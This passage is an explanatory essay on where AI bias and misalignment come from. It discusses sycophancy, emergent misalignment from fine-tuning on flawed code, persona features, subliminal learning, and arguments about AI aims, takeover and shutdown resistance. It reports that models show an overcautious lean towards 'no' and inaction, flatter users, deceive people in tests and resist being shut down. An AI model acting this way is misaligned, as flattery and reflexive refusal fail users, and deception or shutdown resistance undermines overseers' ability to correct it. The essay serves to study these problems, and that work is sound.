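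Asking a model to think harder does not reliably reduce its bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering helps only selectively on the association test, and in the medical study it made no significant difference. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked how it might be wrong, but this depends on someone thinking to ask. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 screen its own answers for harmful content, it flagged almost none of them.

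GPT-4 gave less biased answers when it was asked about one person at a time. It approved of a female student taking science 91 per cent of the time, but when it was asked to divide science and humanities between a man and a woman, it tended to give science to the man. An employer who uses a chatbot to screen applicants could have it assess each one separately, with the names removed.

### Labels that record somebody's judgement

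Many programs learn from records in which somebody has filled in the answer, called a label. A hiring program might learn from records of past employees, with their supervisors' ratings as the labels. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) notes that race and gender biases affect such ratings, and that policing programs learn from recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch.

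Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but the police patrol one heavily and record 50 offences there and 20 in the other. A program that learns from these records will predict two and a half times as much crime in the heavily patrolled district. If the police respond by sending more patrols there, the next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because they would all be biased in the same direction. The police would need a measure that does not depend on where they patrol, such as a survey of residents in both districts. An employer could replace supervisors' ratings with work samples graded by someone who does not know whose they are.

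### A health programme that predicted cost

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Many American hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital, and the scores that one widely used program had given them. The program did not use race. It automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same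 help.

The developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and its cost predictions showed little racial bias. Black patients with a mid-range score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients with the same score $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty in getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and prejudice among doctors. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, scores that predicted cost accurately understated how sick Black patients were.

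To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

No hospital could match this result exactly, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the program was meant to predict. So the researchers also trained three new programs that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each program ranked highest.

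| What the program predicted | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Cost was also a reasonable choice because insurers already record it and the rest of the industry used it.

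The software did what its makers had asked, like the imaginary bottle factory Norbert Wiener warned about. People had made the errors earlier, by giving patients unequal care and by treating cost as a measure of need. Doctors did little to correct this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

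Once somebody had found the error, it was fairly easy to fix. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to make the program predict a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. They did not have to change the training method or the information the program used about each patient.

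### Ratings and flattery

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no recorded right answer, so developers ask raters which of two answers they prefer. A separate network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*, so that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can drift from its earlier behaviour with a setting called β. A small β allows more drift, and in theory training ends with

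new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)/β)

Suppose that 55 per cent of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. The agreeable answer then scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the chatbot agreed half the time before training and β is 0.05, the odds that it agrees after training are e^(0.2/0.05) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which means it agrees 98 per cent of the time. Training has turned the raters' slight preference into near-constant agreement, which hardly any of them would have wanted.

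Researchers call this habit sycophancy. In real training, raters also value accuracy and developers combine several scores, but the combination can still reward sycophancy too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

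Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, talking to a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. These participants also rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

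Given that last result, new raters would probably like flattery too, so collecting more ratings would not solve the problem. Developers could instead ask raters to check answers against reliable sources. They could also test the chatbot with the same question from two users with opposite opinions, and penalise it if its verdict changes to suit each of them. But companies have a commercial reason to keep some flattery, because some customers enjoy it.

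The same process might strengthen prejudice. Bai and colleagues suggest that choosing between pairs of answers may be one reason the models they studied were more biased when comparing two people than when judging one. They did not test this and could not examine how companies had trained most of the models.

### How a majority becomes a rule

Even without raters, training can produce a program like the earlier one that calls every nurse "she". If 70 per cent of the examples in a collection pair a certain job with a man, a program that always guesses "man" is right 70 per cent of the time. One that guesses "man" for a random 70 per cent of people and "woman" for the rest is right only

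0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

of the time. Training that rewards correct guesses will therefore favour a program that never says "woman", unless the program has other clues to go on.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* cites a 2017 example in which programs that labelled the contents of photographs showed more gender bias than the photographs they had learned from. Chatbots can also exaggerate bias. If a model gives two words probabilities of 70% and 30%, picking words at random according to those probabilities keeps the split at 70 to 30. But developers often lower the temperature to make answers more predictable. A temperature of ½ squares the probabilities, which turns 70 to 30 into 49 to 9, or about 84 to 16.

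Balancing the examples would remove this bias, but the program would then be wrong about who currently does the job. Developers could also reward it for saying it does not know, as GPT-4 did on the explicit tests.

### Biases that people do not share

In all these cases, an AI system is biased in the same direction as the people or records behind it, even if its bias is stronger. Some AI systems also have biases that the people or records behind them do not.

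*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people on realistic dilemmas. People often think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing, and this bias was stronger in the models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. On questions like this, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

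The other bias was new. Someone who thinks you should leave your job will answer "yes" to "Should I leave?" and "no" to "Should I stay?", so over many such pairs "yes" and "no" should be equally common. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's "yes" and "no" answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average. For the models the gap was between 9.8 and 33.7 points, and most of them leaned towards "no", so a user could get opposite advice by rewording the question.

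Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of one of the models, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained as a chatbot had both biases and the version with only pretraining had neither. So the biases probably did not come directly from human text. A plausible explanation is that developers reward chatbots for turning down harmful requests, and "no" and "do nothing" usually look like the safer answers. But they compared versions from only one family of models.

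Small changes in presentation can also alter the results of such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could shift when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about what models value do not hold up. This is less damaging to Cheung and colleagues' main finding, that the answers depend on the wording, but their exact percentages might change with another set of prompts.

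Models can also acquire a prejudice while doing a job. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that were equally able. The models came to reserve different tasks for different groups. Their assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models were less fair than older and smaller ones.

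This can happen without any prejudice at the start. Suppose workers from two groups each have an 80 per cent chance of doing a job well. A manager tries one worker from each group, and afterwards always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that one of the first two workers succeeds and the other fails is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent

The group whose worker failed then has no successes on record. The other group already has one, so its record can never fall that low, and the manager never gives the first group another chance. Wu and colleagues found that most remedies had little effect, but explicitly rewarding the models for exploration reliably made them fairer. People make the same mistake, so the mechanism is familiar even though nobody had ever held an opinion about these groups.

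A bias can even come from research about bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen what other people had chosen in circumstances that clearly revealed nothing about those people's real preferences. The models still followed those choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers describing human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies, because models may copy the behaviour a paper describes even when it is presented as a mistake.

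Some biases could harm people in general. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between similar items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. If companies use models to choose suppliers or assess applications, people who write for themselves could lose out.

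### Whether a bias made in training is a human flaw

A "human flaw" can be one that people have or one that people cause. The stereotypes in word embeddings are both. The lean towards "no" is only the second kind, because people do not have this lean themselves but chose the training that apparently produced it.

The second sense is too weak to test the reflection claim, because some human decision lies behind every bias in an AI system. The claim is more informative if it implies that someone who knew the people involved could have predicted the result. Flattery passes this test easily, since anyone who knows that people like agreement could guess that training a model on their ratings would make it flatter them. The health programme passes too, because researchers had known for decades that hospitals spend less on equally sick Black patients. The lean towards "no" does not seem to pass,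 since Vanessa Cheung told 404 Media that it was "quite surprising" because people do not show it, and she wondered where it had come from.

How closely an AI system's decisions resemble people's does not show whether those decisions are good. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A cautious adviser might be right to prefer inaction when a mistake would be hard to undo. But an adviser who says "no" both to leaving a job and to staying in it is contradicting himself, and we can recognize that error without a theory of good values.

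This bias is harder to notice from ratings. A rater who sees only "Should I leave?" may find "no" a sensible answer, and so may another who sees only "Should I stay?" Neither has made a mistake, and the bias appears only when somebody compares the two answers. Developers could ask such paired questions before and after each stage of training to detect the bias and find out which stage introduced it.

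## How language models take on human characters, good and bad

Besides single habits, such as a lean towards "no", language models have traits that go together much as they do in people, so training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it hostile in general. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by treating the assistant that users talk to as a character, rather like one in a novel.

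### One character selected from many

Marks and colleagues start their account with pretraining. To predict how a story continues, a network has to keep track of what its characters want and believe. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A Claude model that had only been through pretraining continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. Networks learn to track the wants and beliefs of real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and Marks and colleagues call each such character a persona.

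Developers can get a pretrained network to act as a rough assistant by giving it a transcript of an assistant answering questions helpfully and having it write the next reply. One early prompt contained fourteen such conversations. According to the persona selection model, post-training then selects and refines one of the characters the network can already portray, rather than building a new agent.

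Some of the evidence that language models take on human characters comes from slips in which they describe themselves as human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to reward such claims, which suggests that the models learned them from human writing, where people often describe themselves this way.

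Evidence from inside the networks supports the same view. Researchers have found a pattern of activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The pattern exists even before post-training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional people. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) calls the assistant the closest thing a model has to a self. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates.

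### Whether something else plays the assistant

A rival view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. A popular cartoon shows the monster in a smiling mask. The mask represents the assistant and the monster represents the network. On this view, the network has aims of its own and plays the assistant only while doing so serves them. If this is right, knowing the assistant's character will not be enough to predict what the system does when the stakes are high.

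At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a program and has no aims at all. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which the network learns a simple rule for switching characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to change character whenever a user seems bored, and so pursue engagement even though none of its characters cares about it.

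Training can produce goal-directed systems that are not human characters, such as the chess program AlphaZero. Marks and colleagues think this is less likely in a language model, because adapting a character the model already has is an easier way to earn reward than developing a new agent. They are unsure whether this will remain true as the amount of post-training grows.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would solve a puzzle about dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it rather than reply. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favour the result that led to the task it preferred, while the network it was made from typically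 gave each result about half the probability.

So the assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant is not supposed to be writing. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired these preferences, and supporters of the operating-system view that the assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. The test rules out only the extreme position that a trained assistant is still a pure predictor of text.

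Other experiments could distinguish between the views better. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might portray Alice, a character who knows the answer and lies, or switch to Bob, a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. Researchers could then ask about 2022, a question only Alice could answer. They could also check whether the true answer is active inside the network while the model denies knowing it.

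The best evidence for a shoggoth would be a model that kept bringing about the same outcome through many different characters, none of whom wanted it. Marks and colleagues see little sign of this. Outside conversations, Claude models mostly produce the kind of text a pretrained network would. One model, given only a request for a poem about cats, treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file. But an agent waiting for a good opportunity would also look harmless until then, so the model's behaviour alone could not rule out such an agent.

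### Flawed code and hostile answers

The most striking support for the persona selection model comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that had a security flaw the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

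The original researchers reported misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, which they had chosen because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, but still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on code.

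Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect.

The persona selection model explains the difference by what each example implies about the assistant. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is a decent programmer and not a malicious one. A decent programmer leaves a flaw like this in 1 task out of 50, and a malicious one in 1 out of 2. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by

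(1/2) / (1/50) = 25

After two flawed answers, the odds of malice are 625 to 99, a probability of about 86 per cent. If the user asked for the flaw, both programmers would supply it, so the answer is not evidence of malice and the odds do not change. Training does not literally perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat training as only an update of this kind.

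Later results complicate the explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the flawed code paired with legitimate requests, and it answered ordinary questions well. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers when the same note was added. For GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, the rate was only 0.3 per cent.

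Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. It tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned.

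### Villains in the training text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They divided its activity into 2.1 million features, found the 1,000 that had grown most after training on bad examples, and tested each one by adding it to the activity of the original model:

new activity = old activity + strength × feature

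The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chain of thought.

Those reasoning models matter because rewards, as Turing noted, carry little information, too little to describe a villain. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

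In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the origin of such features in four open models. When they strengthened a single feature in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, the model gave misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after training on bad advice. They then ran a million web pages through the models to see which pages activated these features most. Many of those pages were about villains, domination and people controlling others, and many came from blogs and fan sites.

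The next step of the experiment did not confirm a direct link between human stories and a model's bad behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues trained the models on the pages themselves, tidied up and paired with suitable questions, at most 4.6 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. When they had another AI model write new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, with few incoherent answers. For the same model, the rate was 4.0 per cent with model-written pairs based on random pages. Both the content and the way it is written therefore matter, but Vetter and colleagues do not know whether the format or the machine's phrasing makes the difference. They also had to use a public collection of web pages, because the companies have not released the text that the models learned from.

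Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that training on flawed code also damages a model's general ability to portray characters. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers originally, 48 per cent after training on secure code, and 73 per cent after training on flawed code. It also contradicted itself more when asked the same question again while playing the same person. Its general knowledge did not measurably suffer. If a model has partly lost the ability to tell people apart, describing it as a villain leaves out part of what has changed.

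It is hard to be sure that a language model has lost a villainous character, even though the character is easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues cut GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20 per cent flawed code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model seemed well behaved until they asked it to format its answers like code, and then 31 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

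In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. To keep the persona contained, they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never said they were Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it. They also often did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, even though this means the opposite. The models had acquired a recognisably human character, but they adopted it partly because of a resemblance in wording.

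### Learning from what people write about AI

If models draw on characters in their training text, the AI characters should matter most, because post-training teaches the assistant that it is an AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Writers on AI have long used a machine obsessed with paperclips as an example of a disaster, and Claude's post-training probably didn't encourage the idea.

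Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent of invented documents added, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. These questions came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set only.

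| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The effect persisted after all the models had received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples then chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

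The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give a bad answer half the time, so a score of 51 per cent may mean that the model had no settled tendency rather than a bad character. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

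AI models wrote the invented documents, so only the first two rows test the effect of what people have written about AI. They suggest that this writing makes models behave worse. However, the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the comparison cannot show which kind caused the worse behaviour.

These models are also tiny by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run for each kind of text, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading companies use. Good portrayals of AI also failed to protect the models from emergent misalignment. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a model's conduct depends partly on how its training text portrays AI. It also suggests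 that developers can do more by adding good portrayals than by deleting bad ones.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In all these cases a reader could at least find the villain, the flawed code or the story about AI in the training text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where the reader would find nothing, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

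1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often said its favorite animal was the cat. Cloud and colleagues found that this preference transferred only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a coded message about cats, because any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

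A hypothetical network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a preference could spread through training data that never mentions it. Suppose the network's choice of numbers depends on *a* + *b*, its liking for cats depends on *a* alone, and both weights start at 0. A teacher that likes cats has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its numbers reflect a total of 1. Training a student to match those numbers has to raise the student's *a* + *b* from 0 to 1. Both weights affect the total equally, so each rises to 0.5. The student now likes cats half as much as the teacher, although nobody trained it to like cats. If liking for cats depended on *a* − *b* instead, the same training would leave the student's liking at 0.

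In real models the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied student models trained with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the addition might have 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The students picked up the teacher's preference best when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best size also differed between a preference for cats and one for eagles.

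The effect also depended on the surrounding words. Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, normally receives an instruction that begins by identifying it as Qwen. In one set of tests, a student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with this instruction and 13 per cent with none. Switching on the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

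Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an accident of the training method. That may be true of the open models they studied, but Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment in a similar way, so the risk is not limited to preferences for pets.

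This case is the hardest to fit into the persona selection model. Someone who asked what sort of character would write "412, 533, 654" would be unlikely to think of a cat lover. A love of cats is a human preference, and a person gave it to the teacher model in plain English. But the student model acquired it through a connection between numbers and animals that exists only in the weights of similar networks.

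According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and others traced the preference for cats to the few digits where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. When they left those digits out of the training, the student no longer picked up the preference. A developer could therefore block the transfer by comparing the two models' predictions and removing the digits where they differ, even though a person reading the numbers would find nothing about cats.

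## Whether the aims of advanced AI would be foreign or inherited

An AI system's aims can be foreign because people cannot describe them, or because people can easily describe them but do not share them. One language model picked up a preference for cats from numbers generated by another model. The preference spread in an odd way, but it is easy to describe.

Most warnings about advanced AI concern aims that people could describe. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines systems whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. These goals are easy to understand, but people would not want a powerful machine to pursue them.

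An aim could also be hard to describe because it depends on an alien concept. Suppose engineers told a system to protect stop signs, but it instead protected whatever had the image property S from Cappelen and Dever's example. It would look obedient until somebody put tape on a sign. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people monitor AI for things they can specify, such as deception and power-seeking, which may be only part of what a model is doing.

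### Whether intelligence brings good aims with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that covering the earth with paperclips is pointless, but under this thesis it would not have to.

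The aim of Arthur Samuel's checkers program came from the weights it used to score positions, not from its search. If Samuel had reversed the sign of every weight, the program would have searched just as many moves ahead, but for ways to lose.

Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what makes a machine powerful. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan very well without being able to grasp them.

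The thesis rules out the idea that intelligence guarantees good aims. But it only concerns which aims are possible, so to predict which aims an AI is likely to have, we also need to know how it was trained. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. That is true of a program like Samuel's, whose author writes the goal into the code. It is less clear for language models, because a pretrained network will imitate a helpful, human-like assistant when given a short transcript, and engineers can't write a simple goal like "count sand" into a line of code.

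Bostrom also argued that people could predict some of a system's behaviour even if its goals were foreign and they knew very little about them. A system with almost any long-term goal has reason to stay switched on and to stop people from changing the goal, since both make success more likely.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer a reason to expect foreign aims in practice. They make the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. It runs roughly like this:

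1. Training strengthens whatever produces high-scoring behaviour, whatever the reason for the behaviour.
2. Many different aims would produce the same behaviour during training.
3. So a trained system will probably end up with a tangle of aims that happened to go with high scores.
4. In new conditions, and with more options, those aims will lead away from what people wanted.
5. A superintelligent system could take over the world and rearrange it to suit its aims, leaving almost nothing that people value.

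Their main evidence is what natural selection did to animals. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now have an urge to hide nuts. They don't need to know that winter is coming, and studies suggest that they lose more than 70 per cent of what they hide. A squirrel that understood winter and planned for it would do better, but it would need a much more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors needed a way to survive before such a brain could evolve.

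The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Sweet food used to be nourishing, and evolution could more easily produce a liking for sweetness than a concept of nutrition. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the difference between what tasted good and what was nourishing mattered little until people invented Oreos and Doritos.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI that aims to help people with one that aims to get people to say they have been helped. If raters could check every answer in training, both would give the same answers and earn the same scores, so the scores would not lead training to favour either one. Their answers would differ only when a user asks about something he cannot check.

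Yudkowsky and Soares see flattery as a sign that models are already learning the wrong aim. Flattery shows that a model can learn a proxy for the intended aim, but this proxy is predictable and comes from a human weakness. Their argument depends on proxies that are strange as well as wrong, because they conclude that the result would be a world people would find worthless.

### What human text changes

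Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, assesses this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He thinks the comparison with evolution fails in an important respect. Natural selection could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genes. But language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean during pretraining, before developers start to shape their conduct, so training can attach motives to concepts the models already have.

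Carlsmith acknowledges that knowing what honesty is does not make anyone honest. But he finds it telling that fairly simple training has produced models that mostly behave well, even in situations somewhat unlike those they were trained on. He complains that pessimists count a chatbot's strange outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard without counting their rarity as evidence that it is easy.

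By the time Carlsmith wrote the essay, models in tests had already deceived people, held back their abilities and resisted being shut down. He observes that they mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or acting out a character. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model turning against people to pursue a strange long-term goal. This fits the persona selection model better than the idea that models have alien drives.

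The human-like motives observed in AI models are weaker evidence about future models than about current ones. Researchers recognise human motives more easily than unfamiliar ones, and the models they have studied had limited opportunities. Similarly, a taste for sugar looked like a taste for nutrition when fruit was the sweetest food available. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that people would find strange motives in today's models if they really understood them.

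In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares AI with human descendants, whose values will also change. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard that change as minor. If any departure from present values makes the future worthless, then our own great-grandchildren are a danger too. Anyone who accepts some departures but not those of AI needs to show that AI's would be much larger or of a worse kind.

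### Whether safe AI needs human values

In his main reply, Carlsmith accepts that the aims may be foreign. He agrees that if a system reshapes the world as hard as it can to suit slightly wrong values, the result may be close to worthless. But he doesn't think developers should build a system that anyone would trust to do that. He thinks they should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that slightly wrong motives are less dangerous in such a system.

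Carlsmith compares two tasks for an image program: identifying photographs that contain cats, and producing the most cat-like image possible. Programs that identify cats make some mistakes no person would, but they are reliable enough to use. Producing the most cat-like image is harder, because searching for an extreme will expose any difference between the program's concept of a cat and ours. He thinks refusing to seize power resembles the first task, so a system that cared about "schmonesty", his word for something slightly different from honesty, might still refuse to lie its way into power.

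This works only if the system is not looking for a way round its own rules. Suppose its idea of honesty wrongly passes 1 dishonest plan in 1,000. If it considers ten dishonest plans, the chance that at least one will pass is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1 per cent

If the system considers 10,000 plans, the chance that its rule permits at least one that cheats is more than 99.99 per cent. A system that chooses the most profitable permitted plan would then probably cheat if cheating pays, without breaking its rule. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Carlsmith considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. The other is giving the rule the right weight, since a system that cared only about avoiding lies would be useless.

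MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so useful systems will be ones that search hard for solutions. Carlsmith partly agrees, because people will want AI to run projects that last for years. But he points out that a few years is still a limited period, and that a system might pursue a distant result only because its instructions say so, and stop when the instructions change.

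### How much depends on power

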